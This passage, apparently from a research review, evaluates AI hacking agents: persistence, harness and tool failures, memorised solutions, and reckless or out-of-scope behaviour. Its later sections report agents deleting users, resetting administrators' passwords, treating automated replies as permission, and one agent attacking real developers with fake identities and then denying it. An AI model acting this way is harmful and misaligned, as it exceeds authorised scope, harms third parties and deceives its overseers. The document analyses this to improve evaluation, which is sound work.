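The three runs are also weak evidence about how often the problem occurs. An agent that solved Enigma half the time would still fail three runs in a row one time in eight. The model and limits differed from those in the main experiment, so the results cannot show what made Enigma harder. The target crashed during one run, and when the researchers resumed the run on a fresh copy, they lost an exploitation task the agent had already chosen. The agent may therefore look slightly more reluctant to attack in the record than it was.

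### Do agents quit too soon?

An agent that stops early may or may not have reached the limit of its ability. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* by telling agents to continue after they stopped. The tasks came from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, the agent receives a description and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build an exploit. Software checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

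Kang and colleagues tested two openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with a limit of 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. In the original harness, a run ends when the model responds without calling a tool, for example to declare that further progress is impossible. The alternative harness instead prompts the agent to keep working, and has the model summarise the history when the context window is nearly full.

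When agents could choose when to stop, they ended more than 90% of runs before the budget ran out. Making them continue raised the average number of capabilities from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. Among runs that continued after a first attempt to stop, 46% of DeepSeek's and 54% of MiMo's gained at least one more capability.

But the gains soon dwindled. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop. Once at least four of the last 20 responses were attempts to stop, the agent almost never gained another capability before the next summary. Agents therefore quit too soon at first, but later on, simply telling them to continue achieved very little.

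The summaries may have made this worse. In 83% of DeepSeek runs and 49% of MiMo runs, at least one summary listed a capability as impossible. DeepSeek tried to stop an average of 66 turns after restarting from such a summary, compared with 116 turns after restarting from other summaries. In 61 cases across the two models, agents later achieved a capability that a summary had listed as impossible.

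Runs in which the agent judged a capability impossible were also about half as likely to achieve it as other runs. Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted only successes after the judgment in those runs, but counted successes at any time in the others. Hard tasks may also cause both the judgment and the failure.

Kang and colleagues provide better evidence with a controlled test of SCoRe, their method for restarting the agent from a summary when it starts trying to stop frequently. SCoRe also has the model record any claim of impossibility as unproven. They tested it on the 21 tasks in which a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had run arbitrary code. The table shows average capabilities over three runs per task.

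| What happens when the agent tries to stop | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 3.51 | 4.10 |
| The agent continues, with a summary only when the window is nearly full | 5.95 | 6.38 |
| SCoRe: restarts after frequent stops and marks claims of impossibility as unproven | 6.65 | 7.62 |
| SCoRe without the "unproven" label | 6.14 | Not tested |
| SCoRe without the restarts after frequent stops | 5.32 | Not tested |

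For DeepSeek, the restarts account for more of the gain than the label does. With the label but no restarts, it scored lower than with ordinary continuation, so telling an agent that its conclusions are unproven may not help unless it also gets a fresh start. These differences are modest compared with the variation between tasks, and this part of the test covered only one model.

Persistence did not make up for a weaker model. With SCoRe and 2,000 turns, DeepSeek ran arbitrary code in 2 of the 21 tasks and MiMo in 5. Mythos Preview had done so in all 21 across its runs of at most 300 turns. Lee and Brumley had also found that coaching agents during a run could help or hurt, depending on the model.

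In *ExploitBench*, the flaw under attack is known to be real, so continuing is more likely to succeed than in most engagements. On a real network, the path may be a dead end, and a message to keep going could encourage fixation. Codex and CyAgent, two agents in a later comparison with human testers, also finished early, but this experiment cannot show how much more they would have found.

Other agents run out of budget before they quit. In *Aftershock* (2026), which tested whether an agent could turn Linux flaws into working attacks on Android, most runs ended this way. Several had already gained higher privileges and ran out while trying to make the exploit reliable.

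### Lost memory or weak planning

The stalled PentestGPT runs seem to support the view that weak planning is the main problem. In each run, the agent did not act on a recorded clue that could have led it forward. On Enigma, the agent did not repeat identical tasks, which it might have done if it had forgotten their results.

A clue in the record may still have been missing from the model's context. The older system dropped earlier messages once a conversation reached about 40 messages, and the run on Bob lasted 32 cycles, probably long enough for this to happen. On Enigma, the database kept every finding, but the Supervisor received only six recent observations, a short history and whatever its open tasks depended on. If an attack required two findings made 30 tasks apart, the agent might never have had both in context at once. It could then have missed the attack without repeating any earlier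 work, so a repetition count of zero does not rule out memory as the cause.

Other experiments suggest that both memory and planning matter. Deng and colleagues added parts to their agent one at a time and tested it on the five-host Windows network. Better tools alone left the number of captured hosts at two. Adding difficulty-based planning raised it to three, and then adding external memory raised it to four. But the planning part also stored the state of the attack in a tree, and memory might have helped more or less if the researchers had added it first.

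Kang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek did worse when they wiped its history and kept only the exploit code that had worked. It averaged 5.17 capabilities, compared with 5.95 when it continued from a summary. Yet a summary can preserve a false belief that an attack is impossible, which leads to bad planning. Weak planning is the better-supported explanation for the stalled runs, but none of these studies shows that it matters more than memory in long engagements generally.

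Lovelace and colleagues propose running Enigma again with the added notes. That would test how memory affects a long attack, but if the notes did not help, the agent might have ignored them or been unable to plan with them. A clearer experiment would vary memory and planning separately, using one model, one harness and a long target with no public solution. It would also record exactly what information was available to the planner at each step.

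The researchers would wait until a finding needed for the attack was no longer visible to the planner, then copy the agent and the target and continue from those copies in four ways.

| Change | Expected result if memory is the limit | Expected result if planning is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Put all earlier findings back in view | Succeeds more often | Mostly fails |
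| Make the planner choose an attack, limit its tries and then make it switch | Mostly fails | Succeeds more often |
| Make both changes | Succeeds more often | Succeeds more often |

If only the combined change helps, the agent needs both better memory and better planning. The researchers should restore all the earlier findings without pointing out the important one, because selecting the right clue is part of planning. They would also need many more runs than the three on Enigma. For example, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 60% would take about 23 runs of each version.

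## Interactive tools and unfamiliar environments

An agent with a good plan and an accurate record still has to operate the programs needed to carry out the plan. Many of these programs were designed for a person who can see that the program is waiting and press a key. The agent may also face systems unlike those in its training data. Test results can therefore understate a capable model's skill, or overstate a weak model's if the practice target is familiar.

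### Why some programs are harder to operate

The easiest tool for an agent to use is a command that runs, prints its result and ends. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, describes the terminal as a compact, scriptable way to access files, running programs and remote machines. The terminal suits a language model well as long as each command ends.

A program that waits for input, such as a login program prompting for a password, doesn't exit until it gets a response. If the harness is waiting for the program to exit, the whole run stops.

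Some programs must stay open between commands. A debugger pauses another program and lets the user inspect its memory, so each command depends on what the previous one did. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, the agent loses the debugging session. Attacks can also need several sessions at once. *AEGIS* (2026), a system that generates attack paths for cyber defence exercises, has to manage shells that listen for incoming connections alongside interactive sessions on different hosts.

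Some tasks require a response within seconds of an event, which is difficult when the model needs several seconds to choose each action. Graphical programs are also difficult, because the harness has to send screenshots to the model and turn its answers into clicks.

EnIGMA (2024), an agent for capture-the-flag tasks (unrelated to the practice machine called Enigma), was an early attempt to handle open sessions. It gave models commands for using a debugger and communicating with a remote server while the main shell stayed available. Its developers also found that models sometimes wrote a command and then invented its output, although no tool had run. This can happen because commands and outputs are both text in the same record. A harness can reduce the problem by cutting off the model's response at the end of the command, and an evaluator can detect it by comparing the model's text with the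 tool's log.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that models had many difficulties with the static command lines of earlier test environments. Its agent, CTFAgent, can keep a network session open and receive each reply immediately. When a model uses a tool such as a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code, it also sees hints that the researchers wrote based on common mistakes with that tool.

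### Hung shells, missed prompts and time limits

Some newer harnesses type the agent's keystrokes into a real terminal, so the agent has to decide how long to wait after each command. The instructions reproduced in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) recommend a tenth of a second for listing a folder, one second for a typical command and longer for slow jobs, but never more than 60 seconds at a time. If the program is still running, the agent can send empty keystrokes to wait again or a key combination to interrupt it.

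After a wait, the terminal harness described in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) copies the screen and uses an "in_progress" label to show the agent whether new text was still arriving at that moment. But a program may print nothing because it has finished, is still calculating or is waiting for a password. The agent can't tell which from the label, so it has to work it out from the rest of the screen.

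In a hypothetical example, a login program takes two seconds to ask for a password, but the harness copies the screen after one. The agent sees no prompt and assumes the login is complete. The prompt appears while the agent is choosing its next command, so the program reads that command as a password and rejects it. The agent may now believe that the real password, which it never entered, doesn't work. The harness copied the screen too early, but a careful agent would have waited again before typing.

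The harness may also be unable to detect whether a command succeeded. The harness studied in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) has a separate channel that can run a new command and return its exact status, but the channel can't return the status of a command the agent has already typed into the terminal.

Evaluators can use the following checks to separate the model's mistakes from the harness's.

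| Problem | Harness at fault | Model at fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell hangs | It offers no way to interrupt a program | It ignores the interrupt key, or opens an interactive program against instructions | Whether the interrupt key worked |
| The agent misses a prompt | It copies the screen too early or cuts off the last line | It receives the prompt but types something else | The exact text that the model received |
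| A command times out | It discards partial output or doesn't report the timeout | It treats partial results as complete | The message after the timeout |
| A session disappears | It starts a new shell for each command | It closes the session or types into the wrong one | Which sessions were open at each step |
| The record contains invented output | It stores the model's text as tool output | It writes a result before any tool has run | The tool's own log |

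*AEGIS* uses extra model calls to prevent some of these mistakes. One checks whether a shell is ready for a new command, and another tracks the state of each terminal. The agent then sees all its terminals together, with their states labelled.

Another approach is to avoid interactive programs altogether. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, told their agent, Cochise, not to use interactive or graphical programs, and stopped any command still running after 10 minutes. The agent then received any partial output and a message that time had run out. They chose 10 minutes because timed events in their practice network typically occurred every five, so a program listening to traffic would have time to catch something. They also banned a vulnerability scanner that the agent had installed in early trials, because its database took hours to download. These rules kept the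 runs from stalling, but they mean the results don't show how well the agent could use the excluded programs.

### Tasks that depend on timing

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker gets between two machines and reads or changes the traffic passing between them. In a September 2025 study, Huang and colleagues report that all six systems they studied had a 0% success rate on man-in-the-middle tasks. The systems had to capture passwords for Telnet, an old remote-login service that sends them unencrypted.

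Huang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the slow cycle of reading and acting, but their examples also include mistakes that faster reactions would not have corrected. Agents tried to redirect traffic on networks configured to prevent it, and to read encrypted connections without a certificate that the other side would accept. In simulated Telnet attacks, the models failed to recognise login prompts even when the captured traffic contained readable passwords.

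The researchers say that adding real-time monitoring to the modular systems resolved the failure. But their only evidence is the gain of five percentage points listed earlier, which is one of the doubtful figures that add up to exactly 100%.

The 0% result is also a poor guide to what agents can do now, because the systems ran on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old models. Cochise, also built on older models, managed a related task by running a program that listened to the network and collected password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords). The program waited for the hashes, so the model didn't have to react in time.

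### Graphical programs

There is much less evidence about graphical programs. Happe and Cito removed the graphical software from their attack machine because the harness could not handle it. ARTEMIS, the agent compared with human testers on a live network, also had trouble with graphical interfaces.

Neither case shows how often a current model would fail if it had screenshots and a working mouse. To measure how much of an agent's difficulty comes from the graphical interface, a controlled test would give one agent the same task twice, once through a graphical program and once through a command-line tool with the same functions. Neither Happe and Cito nor Huang and colleagues ran such a comparison.

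### Nineteen models and 300 servers

The largest of these tests shows how often the result depends on how well an agent operates its tools, even ordinary ones. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the address of a server and asked them to gain a shell, which would let them run commands on it. Each server had one service with a publicly known flaw and either one or three without known flaws. The agents had two scanning tools and Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits. Each attempt had a set limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

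Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview highest and Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. But a server counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts, so single-attempt rates would be lower. The 300 servers also contain only 30 different flaws, each used on ten servers, so the test covers a much narrower range of attacks than the number of servers suggests. An agent that could always exploit 21 of those flaws and never the other nine would score 70%.

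Luo and colleagues attribute 42% of failures to improper use of tools and 46% to tools that could not do the job. In the second group, for example, Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw, or the scanner could not identify the web application. A different set of tools might change these results even with the same model.

The first group includes several simple mistakes. One agent searched for an exploit using a service's exact version number and found nothing, but searching for the service's name alone would have found it. Others opened a port to receive a connection and then set Metasploit to open the same port, which caused a conflict. Agents can recover from this mistake. In one run, the older model Qwen3-235B hit a similar conflict, switched to another port and succeeded.

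Luo and colleagues separate tools from reasoning too neatly when they conclude that tools are the main limit for frontier models. Agents also chose the wrong exploit and kept changing its settings instead of trying another. Correcting this fixation, described earlier, requires better decisions as well as better command syntax.

The test ended once the agent had a shell, so it did not cover movement to other machines. The servers also had no active defenders or decoys, and the newest models tested were from December 2025.

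### Windows company networks

An agent attacking a company network must combine many tools. Most of these networks use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. In Huang and colleagues' study, five of the six systems completed all the Active Directory subtasks. But the subtasks were narrow, such as recovering a password from one configuration file or extracting data through a search page in a hacking puzzle, so completing them is little evidence that an agent can take over a network.

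Happe and Cito tested Cochise, an agent that used OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to run commands, on GOAD (Game of Active Directory). GOAD is a public practice lab with simulated user activity and five Windows servers in three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines managed together. In six two-hour runs, Cochise compromised an average of 1.8 accounts per run, and always at least one. The runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads still open.

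An average of 35.9% of commands in these runs were invalid. Some lacked a required setting and produced an immediate error. Tools accepted others even though they made no sense, such as a command with a placeholder instead of a password hash. Happe and Cito warn that mistakes of this second kind can look like network errors and mislead the agent about the cause. The password-cracking program hashcat failed in 32 of 34 uses because of invalid hashes or formats.

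Changes to a tool can make these errors more likely. Cochise's instructions had to explain that a common tool, crackmapexec, had a more stable successor, netexec, and that the attack machine used different names for another group of tools. The instructions also explained how to use netexec, but 46.7% of the netexec commands were still invalid. The researchers did not test a version with the old tool names, so the effect of the change is unknown.

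Invalid commands did not prevent success, however. The three runs with the highest shares of invalid commands compromised two or three accounts each, while the other three compromised one each. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but an evaluator can't rank agents by their error rates alone.

Newer models have gone much further in the same lab. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, with his own harness, NeuroSploit. He reports that they covered 96 to 100% of the attack techniques in the test, while three Opus models without the harness covered only 21 to 54%. With Opus 4.8, NeuroSploit took over all three domains in 134 minutes.

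The harness contained 22 sets of instructions for Active Directory attacks and seven plans for combining them. These cover the kinds of flaws GOAD was built to contain. The results therefore show that a current model can handle a known type of network when given detailed guidance, but they don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The other six models were run only with the harness, so its contribution to their scores is unknown.

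We also can't measure progress by comparing these results with Cochise's. Dos Santos gave the agents a working account at the start, whereas Cochise had only a list of possible user names. The studies also used different versions of GOAD, and one counted techniques while the other counted accounts. In a replication report also titled *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) say they had to leave out a database program because Microsoft no longer offered it. Two tests of a lab with the same name may therefore involve different software. Happe and Cito also recommend rebuilding the lab after every run, because the agent's actions can damage it.

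*Baselines Before Architecture* offers a better way to compare harnesses. It tested three general coding agents on 104 web-hacking tasks, using the same GPT-5 model, budget, target access and scoring rule for each. It also found that newer models substantially improved results when the harness stayed the same.

### Factories and cloud accounts

Industrial systems and cloud services present different problems from Windows networks. A factory controller may use a specialised protocol, and a wrong command can affect physical equipment. In a cloud account, the attack may depend on a chain of permissions rather than a flaw in any one program.

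Luo, Happe, dos Santos and their colleagues tested agents on ordinary servers and Windows networks, so their success rates can't be applied to unfamiliar environments such as industrial systems. AISI has a simulated industrial range, Cooling Tower, for testing agents. Deng and colleagues' agent failed on PlayerTwo because of an undocumented protocol, which hints at the difficulty, but PlayerTwo is a single practice machine and not an industrial system.

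### Memory of published solutions

Agents may do well on a practice target because they have seen its solution. GOAD has public walkthroughs, and so do the machines that Lovelace and colleagues attacked. Happe and Cito searched Cochise's logs for signs of this, such as the agent using one of the lab's passwords before finding any evidence of it, but found none.

This check can catch an agent using a remembered password, but an agent that remembers which attacks work in GOAD could still carry them out in a logical order without arousing suspicion. The lab's user names also come from *Game of Thrones*, and the agent used the theme to guess passwords. That may be good reasoning rather than memory, but few real companies would have user names that hint at passwords.

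Testing agents on new targets reduces the risk that they have memorised the answers. *MazeRunner* was tested on targets newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data end. But a new target can still contain a familiar kind of flaw. Its difficulty may also differ from that of older targets, so a lower score on new targets doesn't prove that the agent had memorised the old ones.

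An agent can also exploit a flaw that is missing from its training data if its tools already contain the attack. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which has a January 2025 training cutoff, exploited a flaw made public in April 2025. It identified the program on the server, searched for it in Metasploit and ran the exploit it found, so it did not have to invent one.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to test for brittleness is to copy a target the agent can already solve and change one feature of the copy. A person or a script should then confirm that the altered target is still solvable and about as hard as before.

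| Change | What stays the same | What a lower success rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New passwords, host names and addresses | The flaws and the route | The agent relied on remembered details |
| Another vulnerable version of the software | The kind of flaw | It relied on an exact command or version |
| A common program missing from the target | The flaw and the objective | It knew only one way to finish the attack |
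| More services without flaws | The vulnerable service | It struggled to find where to attack |
| A tool renamed on the attack machine | The whole target | It didn't check which tools were available |

In the first test, evaluators can also check whether the agent tries the published password. If it does so without finding that password anywhere on the new target, that is strong evidence that it is relying on memory, and more informative than a lower score alone.

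When Luo and colleagues increased the number of services without known flaws from one to three, the average success rate across the 19 models fell from 38.9% to 36.2%, or 2.7 percentage points. They report this as a relative difference of 7.3%. The change varied by model, with Qwen3-32B falling from 29.3% to 17.3%. The vulnerable service stayed the same, so the experiment measures how well agents cope with distractions, not with unfamiliar flaws.

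They also saw the kind of failure described in the third row. On some servers with only the minimum software, the usual way of getting a shell failed because it needed a program that was not installed. Agents tried one variation after another until they ran out of attempts or time. The researchers don't report success rates for the same server with and without the missing program, so the size of this effect is unknown.

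A larger difficulty may be finding the flaw. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five web-hacking agents separately on finding flaws and exploiting them. Given accurate facts about the target, the agents exploited up to 90.0% of the flaws, but when they had to search for themselves, they generally found only about half of those they were meant to find. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the best result and the second is typical. Still, they fit the finding by Liu and colleagues that hints roughly doubled the best system's score on web tasks.

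Neither the GOAD studies nor the 300-server test compares a published target with a copy that has new passwords, names and addresses, so they can't show how much of an agent's success comes from memory. Such a comparison would need many runs. If an agent solved the original target in 8 of 10 runs and the altered copy in 5 of 10, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. With the same success rates over 40 runs each, it would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

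## Noise, damage and ignored limits

An agent that finds a real flaw, keeps track of its work and reports honestly can still be unsafe to use. While pursuing its objective, it may set off the client's alarms, delete a customer's records or attack a company that never agreed to a test.

### Visibility, harm and scope

A careful operator judges how visible an action will be to defenders, what harm it may do, and whether the authorisation covers it. These invented examples show why each needs a separate judgment.

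| Action | Visibility | Possible harm | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every port on an authorised server within a minute | High | Low | Inside |
| Deleting one record from an authorised database | Low | High, if there is no backup | Inside only if the rules allow changes to data |
| Logging in to a supplier's server with a password found during the test | Low | Low at first | Outside |

To assess how visible an agent was, an evaluator needs the defenders' logs and alerts. Assessing harm requires comparing the target's state before and after the run, and assessing scope requires checking every address and action against the written authorisation. Visibility matters less when the client's security team knows about the test, but attacking a third party is a failure in any engagement.

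An objective such as "obtain the flag" rewards none of these judgments, because the agent scores one point for the right string however it obtained the string. Suppose a careful method succeeds in 60% of runs and causes no damage, while a reckless method succeeds in 65% but damages the target in half of all runs. A developer who compares only scores will choose the reckless method, and training that rewards only the flag will push an agent towards it. The careful method scores higher on average only if the evaluator subtracts more than 0.1 points each time the agent causes damage.

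### The StealthBench experiment

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tests how carefully agents work when nobody asks them to be careful. It began with 11 incidents from bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In one, an agent found a valid key to a company's service and pasted it into a file upload, which leaked the key into the server's logs.

From these incidents, the researchers built 14 small web applications. Each has a flaw that an agent can demonstrate carefully or recklessly, and it gets the flag either way. The researchers told the agent to investigate the service, demonstrate any vulnerability and recover the flag, but did not mention stealth or safety. Eight models attempted the tasks, with up to 50 turns per run. The researchers planned 560 runs, but repeated some because of technical errors and ended up with 771 usable trajectories.

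Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) then each read the full record of every trajectory and a written standard for that task, decided whether the agent had made an operational mistake, and gave a score from 0 to 1. The majority decision was the verdict. The standards cover six kinds of mistake: leaking credentials, making destructive changes, triggering defensive systems, leaving identifying marks in the target's records, mixing working notes with reports, and taking unnecessary actions.

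Dawson and Wood report three measures for each agent:

- Safe success rate: the share of valid runs in which the agent solved the task and the judges passed it.
- Reckless solve rate: the share of valid runs in which the agent solved the task but the judges failed it.
- Stealth@Solve: the judges' average score across solved runs only.

Overall, the agents solved the task cleanly in 43.8% of runs, solved it recklessly in 24.5%, and did not solve it in the rest. More than a third of the successful runs were reckless. The last column of the table shows each model's clean rate, recalculated from the published results so that all 14 tasks count equally.

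| Model | Solved | Clean | Reckless | Stealth@Solve | Clean, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 53.8% | 27.4% | 0.656 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 0.578 | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 86.6% | 50.4% | 36.1% | 0.558 | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 0.611 | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47.1% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.822 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.6% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 0.601 | 36% |
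| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.8% | 34.8% | 29.0% | 0.540 | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 40.9% | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.843 | 30% |

Weighting matters because the models did not attempt each task equally often. Opus 4.8 had ten valid runs on each of the seven tasks where it succeeded cleanly at least once, but five to nine on each of the others. When each task is weighted equally, its lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra shrinks from 14 percentage points to 5.

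The 43.8% figure also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Every run was clean on one task, while on another, agents obtained the flag in 70.4% of runs but never cleanly. The overall clean rate was below 7% on seven of the 14 tasks.

### How agents came to act recklessly

Dawson and Wood looked for the causes of reckless actions in eight trajectories where the agent had written out its reasoning. They chose these eight because the reasoning was detailed, so the sample can't show how common each pattern is. An agent's stated reasons may also be incomplete, or written to fit a decision it had already made.

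In three of the eight runs, the agent hit a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time. The agents understood what the limit was but treated it as an obstacle to get around. Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, meaning that it should make the best use of its remaining requests. It did not consider whether it should stop trying to get past the block.

Agents also kept making changes after they had proved a flaw existed. In one task, a user with permission only to view projects could also create and change them. GPT-5.6 Sol created a new project, which proved the flaw and returned the flag, and then altered an existing one. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the role of an existing administrator and obtained the flag, then deleted all five users. Trinity had demonstrated the same flaw by creating one disposable user with no special rights.

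Sometimes an agent ran its tests on other people's accounts. One application returned the flag when anyone requested a password reset. Opus 4.8 registered its own account and reset that password, but GPT-5.6 Sol guessed email addresses until it found the administrator's, then reset the administrator's password. Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a shared workspace, where it created disposable accounts but then tested on existing users.

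The careful agents in these examples found the same flaws as the reckless ones and took at most one or two extra steps, so a lack of hacking skill can't explain the difference. A harness could prevent some of these mistakes, for example by recording which accounts the agent created and blocking changes to any others.

### What StealthBench can support

The experiment measures what agents do by default. Dawson and Wood write that agents fail "even when explicitly instructed otherwise", but the benchmark's prompts contained no such instruction. An agent that deletes users when told only to find a flag might leave them alone if the prompt forbade changes to existing data. Running every task with and without that rule would show how much of the problem better instructions can solve.

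Despite its name, StealthBench combines actions that are mainly visible, such as leaving an identifying mark, with actions that are mainly harmful, such as resetting an administrator's password. In one of the four tasks that no agent solved cleanly, the judges failed agents for using infrastructure that was persistent or could be traced to them. Traceable traffic would hurt a covert exercise, but in an ordinary authorised test it can help the client distinguish the tester from a real attacker. An evaluator should therefore look at the results for each task before calling an agent reckless.

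The measures also leave out damage done in unsuccessful runs, so an agent that deletes a database and never finds the flag does not count as a reckless solve. The paper is therefore wrong to say that the best model, Opus 4.8, failed to operate stealthily in nearly half its runs. The model solved the task recklessly in 27% of runs and did not solve it in another 19%, and the measures don't show whether those unsolved runs were stealthy.

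All three judges were also among the eight models under test. They were not told which model had produced each trajectory, and all three gave the same verdict on 87.9% of trajectories. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and no human expert checked the verdicts. For the destructive tasks, software could check more reliably by comparing the application's records before and after each run.

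Dawson and Wood hypothesise that training rewards successful exploits without penalising the traces they leave, but they did not test this. The harness may also have contributed, because it stopped any command after 30 seconds, while some rate limits required a wait of 60 seconds. The safe solutions did not require waiting, but an agent that had already run into the limit could not easily back off. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning setting turned off, so its low score may not reflect how it normally behaves.

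### Real targets during an AISI test

In July 2026, agents in an AISI evaluation attacked people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real targets in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

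In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to plant malicious code in software that others use (a supply-chain attack). It proposed a change to an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental name matches. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

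AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's record within minutes, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner, and is now adding such monitoring.

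The unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs by Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts don't give a reliable failure rate for either model. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The design of the test contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI intended the simulated networks to be the only permitted targets, but it did not tell the agents not to attack others on the internet or deceive people. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. The software developer Willison found the outcome unsurprising given the open internet access and missing filters. Those conditions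 explain how the agents could reach real targets, but 112 runs showed no such behaviour, and some of the agents that misbehaved had correct instructions.

In October, AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for simulated ones. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions and let it continue from there, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The researchers then edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would do harm, it often said it would, and then attacked anyway.

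Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend this kind of rerun, and its result is strong evidence against simple confusion as the cause. The model also sometimes wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, which favoured finishing the task, but it never made the opposite mistake.

Anthropic ran replays from one point in the record, after the agent's first attempts had failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The attack was therefore not a rare accident once the agent had reached that point, though the 83% doesn't apply to engagements in general.

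Evaluators can also be at fault when an agent crosses a boundary. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude reached real systems during tests. The prompt had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The harm in such cases is real, but they are weaker evidence of whether the agent would respect a correctly described boundary.

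### Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI drew on the July incident to build a simulation in which agents could attempt similar attacks without reaching real targets. Each run started from a summary of failed attempts at a security task, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did not complete one.

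Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request for permission is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the agent also waits for a clear answer. Evaluators can test this by refusing permission in some runs and not replying in others.

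AISI clarified its instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, Help Net Security reports. Astra justified the attacks as harmless or not forbidden, according to Punto Informatico. Without a rate for these runs, it is unclear how much the new wording helped. The Mythos 5 test doesn't show this either, because AISI gave that model a fact about its target, not a rule.

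Even occasional attacks may be too many for an agent that runs thousands of times. AISI also warns that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation and behaved differently. They might have attacked more freely than they would on a real network because they believed nobody could get hurt, or held back because they suspected their conduct was being tested.

### Does greater capability make this worse?

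In AISI's tests, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than the two older OpenAI models, and Mythos 5 used biased reasoning to justify its actions more often than less capable Anthropic models. But AISI's headline rates for the OpenAI models count only complete attacks, so they combine an agent's willingness to break the rules with its ability to succeed. GPT-5.5, which scored zero, may not have tried, or it may have tried and failed. To separate willingness from ability, evaluators should also count the runs in which an agent takes any unsanctioned step.

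In StealthBench, Dawson and Wood conclude that capability and stealth are largely independent, but their figures don't fully support this. Trinity and Nemotron solved the fewest tasks, and only about 15% of their solves were reckless. For the other six models, the share ranged from 34% to 45% and did not consistently rise with the number of tasks solved. Trinity and Nemotron may be more cautious, or they may have mostly solved tasks where the obvious solution was also the careful one.

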